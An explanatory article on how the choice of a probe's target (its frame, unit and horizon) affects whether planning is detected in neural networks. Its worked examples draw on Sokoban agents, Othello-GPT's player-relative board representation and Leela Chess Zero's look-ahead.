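# How a Probe's Target Definition Affects Whether Planning Is Detected in a Neural Network

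## What a probe for planning is asked to find

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers in the layer before it. Nobody decides in advance what the activations encode. What they come to encode is a by-product of training the network to produce good outputs.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains, after the network itself is trained, to find out whether the network's activations encode a chosen variable. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method in language processing to studies from around 2015, which looked for grammatical and semantic properties in the vectors that represent words. Researchers have since taken on the harder problem of testing whether a network that plays a game or writes text holds, before it acts, information about what it will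 do several steps later. To train such a probe, they must first define "what it will do later" precisely enough to give every training example one label, and the result of the experiment can depend on that definition.

### The linear probe

Most of the experiments in this area use linear probes. Let g be the activations at some point in the network, a vector of d numbers. For each class k that the variable can take, the probe has a weight vector w_k, also of d numbers, and computes the score

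l_k = w_k · g

A linear probe computes a score for each class by multiplying each activation by a weight and adding up the products. It predicts the class with the highest score. Training turns the scores into probabilities and adjusts the weights until the correct class gets a high probability on labelled examples. The network's own parameters stay fixed. The researcher then tests the probe on examples not used in training.

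Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes of this type on an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Each layer of the agent's network has 32 activations per square, and the variable had five classes, so the probe for one layer needed only 160 weights.

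One reason to keep probes this simple is that a large, flexible probe can compute the variable itself, and its success then reflects the probe more than the network. A linear probe can do little computation of its own. It cannot multiply two activations together, or look something up in one place and use the result to decide where to look next. When it succeeds, the information must already be in the activations in a nearly finished form. But a linear probe can miss information that needs one more computation to reach the form the researcher chose.

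Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, is misleading when one class is much more common than the others. In Sokoban the agent never steps onto most squares again, so a probe that always outputs "never" has high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The F1 score for a class is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the true members of the class that the probe finds.

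One comparison probe was usually right but had a low macro F1. It saw only the visible content of a single square and had to predict the direction, if any, from which the agent would next enter it. It predicted "never" almost every time, and 83% of those predictions were right. Its F1 score was about 0.90 on "never", 0.23 on one direction and zero on the other three, for an average (macro F1) of about 0.23.

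### Look-ahead and planning

Researchers look for two abilities, look-ahead and search, and look-ahead is the weaker. A network looks ahead if it internally represents future moves and relies on them to choose its present move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested for look-ahead in the network of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. They distinguish it from search, in which a player compares several possible lines of play. Their experiments followed only one line and did not test whether the network compares lines.

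Planning requires more. Bush and colleagues treat a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and they count an agent as planning if it meets three conditions:

- it forms plans;
- it evaluates them by predicting their consequences;
- the plans influence how it acts.

Bush and colleagues note that their definition of planning is close to the way classical AI and neuroscience use the word. Definitions in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, usually also require the agent to consult an explicit model of its environment. Bush and colleagues drop that requirement because the agent they study has no such model, so the requirement would rule out planning before any experiment.

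The definition of planning has to be worded differently for language models, because their actions are words. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires an internal representation of a future word or concept that causes the model both to produce that word later and to write a context that fits it. Its simplest example is a model about to name the job of someone who handles financial records. If a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a", and then "accountant", it meets both conditions. A model completing "The capital of Texas is" may well represent "Austin" as soon as it reaches "Texas", but this is probably not planning, because the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

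A probe mainly tests the first of Bush and colleagues' three conditions, that something like a plan is present. Testing whether the network evaluates the plan and whether the plan influences its actions requires other experiments.

### The target as a labelling rule

A probe's target is the variable it must predict, and is easiest to understand as a rule for assigning labels. Usually the rule depends only on the input. For example, anyone can answer "Is there a box on this square?" by looking at a picture of the board.

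Targets about an agent's future are different because they can be labelled only after the agent has acted. Bush and colleagues define theirs as a function of the current board, a square on it, the boards the agent has already seen in the episode, and the agent's parameters, which are included because they determine what the agent will do next. In practice, the researcher lets the agent play, records the whole episode, and then labels each moment according to what happened afterwards.

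Because the labels describe what the agent did, two agents facing the same board can have different correct labels. The same agent's labels also change as it trains, so Bush and colleagues had to build new data and train new probes for every stage of training they examined. If the agent changes its plan halfway, the labels may not match what it intended earlier, and a probe that correctly reads the abandoned plan gets a lower score.

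Some researchers take labels from a known solution so that the labels don't depend on the network's behaviour. Jenner and colleagues labelled chess puzzles with the best line of play and kept only the puzzles the network solved, because they saw no reason to expect a network to represent the solution to a puzzle it fails.

### A corridor of five squares

An invented example shows how much the rule matters. A corridor has squares numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent on square 2 is about to walk right, one square per step, to square 5, where the episode ends. The table below gives the labels under three targets. The middle column gives them one step later, and the last column gives them for an agent that starts from square 2 but pauses for one step on square 4.

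| Target | Agent on square 2 | One step later, agent on square 3 | Agent on square 2, will pause on square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action in three steps (one label for the whole corridor) | RIGHT | NONE | WAIT |
| Will this square be entered in the next two steps? (squares 1 to 5) | no, no, yes, yes, no | no, no, no, yes, yes | no, no, yes, yes, no |
| Direction of the next entry to this square (squares 1 to 5) | NEVER, NEVER, RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT | NEVER, NEVER, NEVER, RIGHT, RIGHT | NEVER, NEVER, RIGHT, RIGHT, RIGHT |

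The agent takes the same route in every column, but the action label takes three different values. The direction labels change only on the square the agent has just entered. The pause does not affect the two-step labels here, but a pause before the agent set out would, because the agent would then reach only square 3 within the two steps.

Two networks could both walk this corridor perfectly but store their plans differently. The first stores an arrow for each square on its route, showing which way it will enter, and no record of timing. A linear probe can read the direction of next entry directly from those arrows. Predicting the action in three steps is much harder. On a grid with turns, the probe would have to find the agent, follow two arrows and report the next one, which a weighted sum cannot do. The second network stores a list of its coming actions in order. A linear probe can easily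 read the action in three steps from that list, but not the direction of next entry, because working out which square each action leads to requires tracing the route from the agent's position. Both networks have a plan, but a researcher who picks the wrong target could conclude that either one has none.

A network stores a piece of information in its own format, and a probe's target can fail to match that format in at least three respects: frame, unit and horizon.

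**Frame** is the reference point for the labels. The corridor labels use fixed directions, so an agent walking the other way would get LEFT instead of RIGHT. Labels relative to the agent could be FORWARD in both cases. If the network stores "forward", then "right" depends on both that and the direction the agent faces, and a linear probe may not be able to combine them. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found this problem in the board game Othello, where linear probes did poorly when discs were labeled black and white and almost perfectly when they were labeled "mine" and "yours".

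The **unit** is the thing that gets one label. It is the whole corridor in the first row of the table and a single square in the other two. In text, it may be a token (a word or piece of a word), a paragraph or a whole answer.

**Horizon** is how far into the future the rule extends. "In three steps" is a fixed offset, and "in the next two steps" is a window. "The next entry" has no time limit except the end of the episode, so it is a next-occurrence target. In the studies of future words that *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reviews, the probe's designer fixes the offset beforehand.

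In Sokoban, the choice of unit and horizon made a large difference. Bush and colleagues' probes barely beat their baseline when predicting the agent's action in n steps, but beat it easily when predicting the direction from which the agent would next enter a square.

### Baselines

A probe's score means little without a baseline, such as the score of the same kind of probe trained on the raw input instead of the activations. Some of what an agent will do can be predicted from the input alone. For example, a probe can learn from the picture of the board that the agent will never enter a wall. Only the margin over this baseline counts as evidence about the network. Checking what the input reveals can also expose a bad target. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) gave a language model small symbolic mazes with two branches and planned to probe for the end point of the branch that the model did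 not choose. An audit of 300 pilot mazes found that this was always the end point with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. The target could be predicted perfectly without any information about paths, so Sion dropped it before looking at any activations.

A probe's score can also be compared with its score on an untrained copy of the network, which has the same structure but random parameters. The copy's layers still pass on a scrambled version of the input, and a probe can often recover enough of it to score above chance. Jenner and colleagues' probe predicted a chess move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy on the trained network and 15% on a random copy, so training accounts for most of the score. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) probed a network that builds candidate drug molecules and could read off properties such as polarity and size.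 An untrained copy gave nearly the same scores, so they concluded that the probes reflected how the network takes in a molecule. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes this comparison as a routine test. Its title refers to a study in which a standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

### Why success does not show use

Even if the probe beats both baselines, the network may not use what the probe reads, because the probe's training does not depend on how the network turns its activations into output. Belinkov describes experiments in which removing a property from a language model's activations did not necessarily hurt its performance much, even though a probe had read the property well. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its future words, but the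 model has nothing to plan. For these reasons, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends that researchers treat probes only as a source of hypotheses. The usual next step is an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations. In the simplest version, the researcher adds the probe's weight vector w_k to the activations, which pushes them towards class k, and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. Nanda and colleagues did this in Othello, and Bush and colleagues in Sokoban.

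### What a failed probe rules out

Early users of probes often took a low score to mean that the network did not represent the property, or did not represent it usefully, and Belinkov quotes several who did. The modern view is more cautious. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a negative result shows only that a linear probe cannot read the property at the chosen point in the network. Sion states the principle that a failed detection is evidence only about the instrument used and the cases tested.

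In Sion's own experiment, the first target leaked, so Sion replaced it with the state two steps along the unchosen branch and fixed the analysis before seeing the test data. The probe got 2% of the test pairs right, against 19.5% for a simple baseline that used features of the text and the model's choice. The failure may lie in the probe. Later checks found that the fixed word vectors it used to tell the candidate answers apart could not reliably recover even some labels printed in the prompt. Sion does not claim that the model lacks a representation of the unchosen branch.

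This difficulty remains even when the probe works well. A null result shows only that the probe does no better than its baseline for one target. People usually want to conclude that the network does not represent its future actions, which is a claim about every reasonable target. Success with any one target would refute that claim, but even ten failures don't rule out the targets nobody tried. In the corridor, a researcher could test the action in one step, two steps and so on up to ten, find nothing each time, and still miss a complete route stored as arrows on squares.

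Researchers can't avoid choosing targets by testing everything with a more powerful probe. A flexible enough probe can recover anything that is computable from the input, so it would find "plans" in networks that have none. A useful claim that planning is absent has to name the kind of probe and the range of targets it covers. Researchers have to choose that range beforehand, and Belinkov observes that probes are mainly useful to people who already expect a particular property to matter.

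## Absolute and player-relative colour in Othello

In Othello, linear probes could read "mine" and "yours" but not "black" and "white", even though anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one set of labels into the other. This is the clearest example of a probe that failed because of its frame. The probes read the present board, and the network's training rewarded legal moves, not winning ones, so the results show how a frame affects a probe but are no evidence of planning. The algebra behind them also applies to future positions, where it links the choice of frame to how far ahead the probe looks.

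### A network trained only on moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each disc is black on one side and white on the other. Four discs start in the centre, and black moves first. A move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the player then flips every trapped disc. A player with no such move passes. A disc can change colour many times, sometimes because of a move on the far side of the board, so reconstructing the position from a list of moves takes work.

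In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT on such lists. It is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with eight layers and 512 activations per layer for each move in the list. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for every square except the four in the centre. Each token names only a square, so the input doesn't include which player moved or the colour of the disc. The network predicts the next move from the moves so far. Its 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move equal probability.

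On games outside the training set, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, against 93.29% for an untrained copy. Li and colleagues also trained a version on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorising games can't explain the performance.

### Linear probes for black and white

To find out whether the network keeps a record of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The linear probes got at least 20% of squares wrong at every layer. Always answering "empty" gets 47% wrong, but linear probes on an untrained copy of the network got only about 27% wrong, so training the network reduced the probes' error rate by only six or seven percentage points.

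Li and colleagues then tried a probe with two layers, which can compute intermediate values and combine them. Its error fell to 1.7% on the trained network and stayed above 25% on the untrained copy. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation has no simple linear form.

Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the two-layer probe reported a different colour for one disc. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, which showed that it used the representation. They had therefore found the board despite labelling discs as black or white, but those labels led them to a wrong conclusion about its format. Researchers who had used only linear probes with the same labels would have found little more than in the untrained copy, and could easily have concluded that the network does not represent the board.

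### A neuron that changed its meaning every move

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (2023), Nanda describes how the better frame, player-relative colour, was found. At the time, researchers disagreed about how to interpret Li and colleagues' result. Chris Olah had predicted that the two-layer probe was computing colour from simpler variables that the network stored linearly. Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

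Before testing new labels, Nanda compared two versions of one game that differed only in the last move, which changed whether the square C0 was a legal next move. (In Nanda's notation, the letter gives the row and the digit gives the column, counted from zero.) Nanda copied the values of individual neurons from one version into the other to see which restored the original prediction. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 alone restored about 75% of the difference.

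To find out when this neuron was most active, Nanda ran 50 games and looked at the 1% of positions where its activation was highest. In some of them D1 held a white disc and E2 a black one, and in others the colours were the other way round. Within a game, the pattern alternated from move to move. When Nanda reversed the colours on every second move, D1 always held a disc of the opponent and E2 always held one of the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move when it is empty.

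Nanda wrote in research notes at the time, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based". To test this, Nanda trained one linear probe on odd-numbered moves, when black is to play, and another on even-numbered moves, when white is. Both still used the labels black, white and empty, and both were nearly perfect. They were also close to negations of each other, so the direction in the activations that meant "black, not white" for one probe meant "white, not black" for the other. Each probe worked fairly well on the other's moves once Nanda swapped black and white in its answers, with more errors in the corners. Nanda left out games with passes.

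### One probe for all moves

The results from the two separate probes suggest that a single target could work for all moves. Nanda and colleagues trained one linear probe on all moves, labelling each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means that the square holds a disc belonging to the player about to move. The table gives the percentage of squares that each probe classified correctly at four of the eight points where they read the network.

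| Probe and labels | First point | Third | Fifth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2 | 74.9 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| Two-layer, black/white/empty | 63.4 | 93.3 | 97.5 | 98.7 |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9 | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

A baseline that always picks the most common state of a given square at a given stage of the game scores 61.8%. After the first point measured in the network, the linear probe trained on black-and-white labels stays near 75% as depth increases, while the other two probes improve. In the deepest layers, a linear probe trained on player-relative labels does better than a two-layer probe trained on black-and-white labels.

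Nanda and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the information the probe reads. They took 1,000 partial games, chose one disc in each, and added the probe's "mine" or "yours" vector for that square to the activations at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move left out as an error. Adding the vector cut the average number of errors per position from 2.72 without intervention to 0.10, slightly better than the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more elaborate method. For erasing a disc, the average fell from 2.73 to 0.02.

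The network has other ways to find legal moves besides computing the board. In the second half of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the full correct board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few empty squares remain. Their intervention still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network also uses the board at that stage.

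### Why black and white defeat a linear probe

Two facts determine the colour of a disc: whose turn it is, and whether the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is.

| Player to move | Disc belongs to | Colour of the disc |
|---|---|---|
| Black | the player to move | black |
| Black | the opponent | white |
| White | the player to move | white |
| White | the opponent | black |

Write T = +1 when black is to move and T = −1 when white is. Write m = +1 for a disc of the player to move and m = −1 for a disc of the opponent. If c = +1 stands for black and c = −1 for white, then

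c = T × m

A disc's absolute colour depends on whether it belongs to the player to move and whether that player is Black. The disc is black when both are true or both are false, and white when only one is true. This relationship is an exclusive or (XOR), which a linear probe can't compute from those two facts alone.

If the activations contain T and m as separate quantities, a linear probe can only compute a score such as a × T + b × m + a constant. A positive weight on m helps when black is to move, because "mine" then means black, but it does at least as much harm when white is to move, because "mine" then means white. The same goes for a weight on T. If the four cases are equally common, training ends with both weights at zero, and the probe gives black and white equal probabilities on filled squares. A linear rule can get three of the four cases right, but ordinary probe training does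 not lead to it.

This also explains Nanda's two probes. T is constant within the odd-numbered moves, so colour equals m and a linear probe can recover it. Within the even-numbered moves, colour equals −m, so the best weights are the same but with the opposite sign. Training one probe on all moves amounts to averaging the two sets of weights, which cancel.

This problem doesn't affect empty squares, because "empty" means the same for both players. A square is empty if no move in the list names it, and a played square never becomes empty again. Nanda and colleagues' probe distinguished empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy right after the network first gathered information from earlier moves. Whether a disc changed colour on the latest move also doesn't depend on the player, and a linear probe for that label reached an F1 score of 0.97.

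The linear probe's low accuracy is roughly what we would expect if it identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest. In Li and colleagues' data, 53% of squares were empty, which predicts an accuracy of 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5, or about 76%. With 46% empty, which matches the chance baseline in Garg's *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), the prediction is 73%. Nanda and colleagues measured 75% and Garg 74.5%. Li and colleagues' best linear probe did slightly better than the estimate, at just under 80%. If it got every empty square right, it was also right on about 57% of the filled ones, so it had found some weak regularities in colour but had not come close to recovering the board.

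Garg also compared the probes with a baseline that uses the move list without computing flips. A classifier given the move number, the square, and when and by whom that square was played, if ever, reached 80%. The linear probe for black and white scored lower, so its score is no evidence that the network computes flips. For mine and yours, the same kind of classifier reached 81% and the linear probe reached 98.6%.

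A more powerful probe can make up for the wrong frame because it can do the multiplication. With T and m equal to +1 or −1, the product is |T + m| − 1, and a two-layer probe needs only two intermediate values to compute it. Nanda suspected that Li and colleagues' probe had learned something like this. The probe still needs enough data to learn the product, however. Garg trained on only about 4,700 positions per square, and the non-linear probe got 89% with black and white but 98.5% with mine and yours.

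Nanda and colleagues remark that the relative frame is natural in hindsight. The rules treat both players alike, so the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. A network that stores "mine" and "yours" therefore needs one rule for each pattern, instead of the two it would need if it stored black and white. Nanda and colleagues call the original choice of labels an example of "projecting our preconceptions".

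### Later work on Othello networks

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, trained their own networks of the same design and found the same gap. In an eight-layer network, the accuracy of linear probes for "black" and "white" stayed between 74.9% and 75.8% at every layer, while the accuracy of probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% to 99.5%.

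They also found a likely source of the player-relative frame. Many of the network's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier positions in the input, attended only to moves by the player about to move or only to the opponent's moves. Nearly every head in the third and fourth layers was one of these two kinds. Such a head sorts discs by who placed them without assigning either player a colour.

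Probes for player-relative colour could read the board even in places where the network did not appear to use it. Hazineh and colleagues edited the board encoded in the activations and checked whether the predicted moves changed to match. They did mainly in the middle layers and early in the game, but not in the last two layers, where the probe was close to its highest accuracy. A linear probe could also read the board in a single-layer network, which played legal moves about 95% of the time, but editing that board did not change the network's moves as expected.

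Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied how the network uses the board in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions. The questions covered whether a square was mine, yours or empty, which square the last player had chosen, and which discs had just flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, a tree with at most four questions in a row explained more than 70% of the variation in activity.

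A typical rule has the form "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine". In terms of black and white, it would become two rules, one for each player's turn. Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons tied to one pattern. For squares outside the middle of the board, when that pattern made a move legal, the move's probability fell to under 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made it legal. The neurons therefore contribute to the prediction, but other mechanisms clearly do too.

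Does each square have its own private version of "mine", or do all squares share one? An ordinary linear probe can't answer this, since it learns 192 unrelated weight vectors, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe with a vector r for each square and a vector f for each label. The probe turns the activations into a matrix B and scores a combination of square and label as

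score = r · (B f)

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, against 98,304 for the ordinary linear probes. The label vectors needed only two dimensions, one separating empty squares from filled ones and the other separating the discs of the player to move from the opponent's. The same contrast between mine and yours therefore applies to every square. Lee and colleagues could also reconstruct the ordinary probes almost exactly from this one, and changing one or several squares through B changed the network's predictions with close to zero errors. Since they used player-relative labels from the start, their work describes the format in more detail but does not compare absolute and player-relative colour again.

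Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, ran Othello-GPT on games that contained illegal moves and trained linear probes on its activations to recognise them. The probes could identify moves made out of turn, which would have been legal for the other player. A representation of only which discs are black and which are white would not be enough to separate these from legal moves, because the same move on the same board can be legal for one player and illegal for the other.

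### Language models trained on chess

The evidence for the same frame in chess is less clear. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained transformers to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. Linear probes assigned each square one of 13 labels (empty, or one of six types of piece for either side) and were right on 99.6% of squares in a 16-layer network, compared with 74.7% in an untrained one. Karvonen then subtracted the vector for a piece that the network was about to move, to simulate its removal from the board. The share of predicted moves that were legal without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92%.

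Karvonen followed the mine-and-yours scheme, but used one set of probes for white's moves and another for black's. Within each set, the same player is always to move, so "mine" always refers to the same colour. The probes would therefore work equally well on a network that stored white and black and on one that stored mine and yours. Distinguishing these networks requires either comparing the two sets of probes, as in the comparison that showed Nanda's probes to be near negations of each other, or training a single probe on both players' turns.

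According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), earlier studies of chess language models had found that linear probes worked for mine and yours but not for white and black. That paper's experiments read the chess board only on white's turn, so the two frames again give identical labels.

Newer results contradict the claim that probes for white and black must fail. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 chess networks and probed them with fixed white and black labels after both players' moves. When they trained the probe only after the network was finished, its accuracy ranged from 82% to 97%, depending on the training data. Empty squares inflate these figures, as they do in Othello. But on squares that held a piece, or where the probe predicted one, the best probes were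 right 92 to 93% of the time, even though they had to identify the type of piece as well as its colour. The Othello calculation would give 50% for colour alone.

One possible reason is that chess pieces never change sides, so the network can carry a piece's colour along from its starting square, whereas in Othello it must recompute ownership after every flip. Balogh and Jelasity do not test this conjecture. They found that in most of their networks the board read by the probe had no causal role in predicting the next move, so a network may not use the white-and-black board that a probe can read. The mine-and-yours frame is well established for Othello-GPT, but it is not a rule for every network that plays both sides. The question does not arise for some chess engines, such as Leela Chess Zero, because their input shows the board from the mover's side.

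### The frame of a future position

In a game with alternating turns, a label such as "mine" becomes ambiguous when it refers to the future, because it can mean either the player who moves now or the player who will move then. The argument below is deduced from the formula above, not from experiments. Othello-GPT would be a poor place to test it, because its training games were random, which leaves little about the distant future to predict.

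Suppose a network does predict who will own the disc on a certain square k moves from now, and stores the answer from the point of view of the player to move now. Call this quantity u, with u = +1 for "mine" and u = −1 for "yours". If nobody passes, the player to move in k moves is the same as now when k is even and the other one when k is odd. From the point of view of the player who moves then, the owner is

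(−1)^k × u

Either definition of "mine" and "yours" works when the offset k is fixed, because the factor (−1)^k is then the same for every example. At three moves ahead, for instance, "mine then" always means "yours now", so a linear probe only has to reverse the sign of its weights.

If k varies between examples, the sign does too. This happens with any next-occurrence target, such as the owner of a disc the next time it flips. When odd and even offsets are equally common, the labels agree with u on only half the filled squares, so the weights cancel, as they did for black and white. When 80% of the offsets are even, a probe that reads u perfectly is right on 80% of the filled squares, and a researcher might mistake the errors for weak foresight. The table shows the outcome for a network that stores u, with examples from both players' turns.

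| Labels for the future disc | Same offset in every example | Offset varies, odd and even equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Black or white | fails | fails |
| Mine or yours, for the player who moves then | works | fails |
| Mine or yours, for the player who moves now | works | works |

For a network that stores the answer from the point of view of the later player, the last two rows trade places.

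Absolute labels are easy to mistake for player-relative ones at the end of the game. In a full game of 60 moves without passes, black makes the odd-numbered moves and white the even-numbered ones, so white always moves last. If a researcher labels the final discs as "mine" or "yours" for the player who makes the last move, "mine" always means white. These labels are therefore absolute, and a linear probe will fail on them for the same reason it fails on black and white labels.

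A poor choice of reference player can also make the target trivial. For example, a chess probe might predict whose piece will next land on a given square. If the label is relative to the player who makes that move, it is always "mine", since players move only their own pieces. Labelling relative to the player to move now avoids this, because the piece could belong to either player.

When a player has to pass, the opponent moves twice in a row and the sign flips from that point on. Even a fixed offset gives the wrong sign when an odd number of passes falls in between. The list of moves does not mark passes, so the network has to infer them. Garg found that Othello-GPT's predictions were legal in 99.94% of positions overall and in 98.67% of those straight after a pass. After a single pass, labels based on odd and even move numbers, like those of Nanda and colleagues, are wrong for the rest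 of the game, so a careful labelling rule would work out from the board who is to move.

Nanda's method of splitting the data also works here. A researcher whose target has a variable offset can train one linear probe on the examples with even offsets and another on those with odd offsets. If both probes succeed and their weights are nearly negations of each other, the network stores the future owner, and the labels only used the wrong point of view.

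## Future chess moves indexed by square

Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that, unlike Othello-GPT, plays to win. The engine's input already determines the frame, but they still had to choose which future move the probe should predict and which line of play that move should come from. They made these choices after studying how the network works.

### The network and its input

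The full engine combines a neural network with a tree search over possible continuations. Jenner and colleagues removed the search and studied only the policy network, the part that takes in one position and outputs a probability for every legal move in a single pass. Even without search, a bot using a slightly smaller version of this network has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well above most amateurs but below the best human players.

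The network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every layer computes 64 lists of 768 activations, and every square can receive information from every other. At the end, the network scores each move from only two of these lists: the one for the square the piece leaves and the one for the square where it lands. (Jenner and colleagues call the landing square the "target square", which has nothing to do with a probe's target.)

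Leela's input consists mainly of 12 grids of zeros and ones, one for each type of piece on each side. The sides are "player" and "opponent" instead of white and black, and the board is turned so that the player to move is always at the same edge. Leela is therefore given the player-relative view of the board that Othello-GPT had to compute.

As in Othello, labels for future moves need a fixed point of view. Leela flips the board each turn, so if a researcher recorded the opponent's reply in the next turn's orientation, the label would name the wrong square in the current position.

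Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, which chess players call a half-move or ply. The first and third moves are the player's own, and the second is the opponent's reply. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4.

### Finding the squares that matter

Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store later moves on their own squares, since it scores its immediate move from the squares involved in that move. They tested this with activation patching, the method Nanda had used to copy neuron values between two versions of an Othello game.

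The researchers ran the network on a puzzle and on a version with one small change, such as an extra pawn. They then reran the original puzzle, but replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the changed version, and let the later layers run as usual. If the network's probability for the right move falls, the original activations held information it needed.

The alteration has to be subtle, or it will disturb everything at once. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred candidate alterations and kept those that pushed Leela's probability for the best move below 10%. They then chose the one that least changed the output of a much weaker network.

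Jenner and colleagues measured the effect of patching in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In the early layers, patching the altered square had the largest effect, since nothing else in the input differs. In the last layers, the largest effect came from patching the first move's landing square, which the network uses to score that move. In between, patching the third move's landing square also had a large effect. At layer 10, it lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to take 50% down to about 37%.

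The second move's landing square showed no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the opponent's reply may be obvious in most of these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply may not make the first move look any worse.

In the example, information at h4 must reach g6 to affect the choice of the first move. Each attention head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, which set how much information each square receives from each other square. When Jenner and colleagues patched the network's 360 heads one at a time, one head in layer 12, L12H12, had by far the largest effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting this single weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 to zero had a much smaller effect.

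Other heads follow the movement pattern of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. In puzzles with lines longer than three moves, Jenner and colleagues blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads that match the piece landing there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles, which suggests that the network also works out what the third move would lead to.

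### The bilinear probe

By this stage, Jenner and colleagues knew which future move mattered, where to look for it, and which other square the network connected it with. They gave their probe the same structure as L12H12. Let g_y be the activations on square y, and let t1 be the landing square of the first move, which they take from the network's own output. The probe gives each square y the score

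score(y) = (U g_y) · (V g_t1) + c

The probe learns the constant c and the matrices U and V, each of which turns 768 activations into 32 numbers. It predicts that the third move will land on the square with the highest score. The score is called bilinear because it is linear in the activations of either square when the other's stay fixed. Unlike a linear probe, this probe multiplies activations from two squares.

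A second probe of the same form, with its own matrices, then predicts the third move's starting square by comparing each candidate with the landing square. It receives the true landing square during training and the first probe's prediction during testing. In the example, the first probe should predict h4 from g6, and the second should predict d4 from h4.

Jenner and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer on 70% of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92% after layer 12, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network. In their plot, these figures are for the landing square, although the abstract describes the 92% as accuracy on the move.

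The published results include no plain linear probe. The simplest one would score each square with a single weight vector, as w · g_y, so the score could not depend on which first move the researcher asks about. Such a probe might do well if the network marks only one square for a later move, but it would do worse if the network marks several squares, each for a different first move. The results don't show which is the case, so they are not evidence that linear probes fail to detect future chess moves.

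The unit of the target matters as much as the type of probe. Suppose a researcher trained a probe to predict one label for the whole board, "the move two turns from now", from the activations of one fixed square. The square that holds the most important information changes from puzzle to puzzle, so this probe would usually read the wrong square. It could easily fail to detect the third move even if the network had worked it out.

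### What the choice of puzzles fixes

The 92% applies to a narrow set of positions. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a recorded best line for both sides. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- a weak network with 390,000 parameters gave each of the player's moves at most 10% probability;
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%;
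- the weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

About 22,500 puzzles remained. The first condition removes puzzles that simple pattern matching can solve. The third condition ensures that the line is forcing, so that the label refers to a single move. Otherwise, the player's third move would normally depend on the opponent's reply.

Because of the second condition, the researcher knows which line to look for. Jenner and colleagues explain that a puzzle has only one right continuation, but a network that fails to solve it could be representing any of many wrong continuations.

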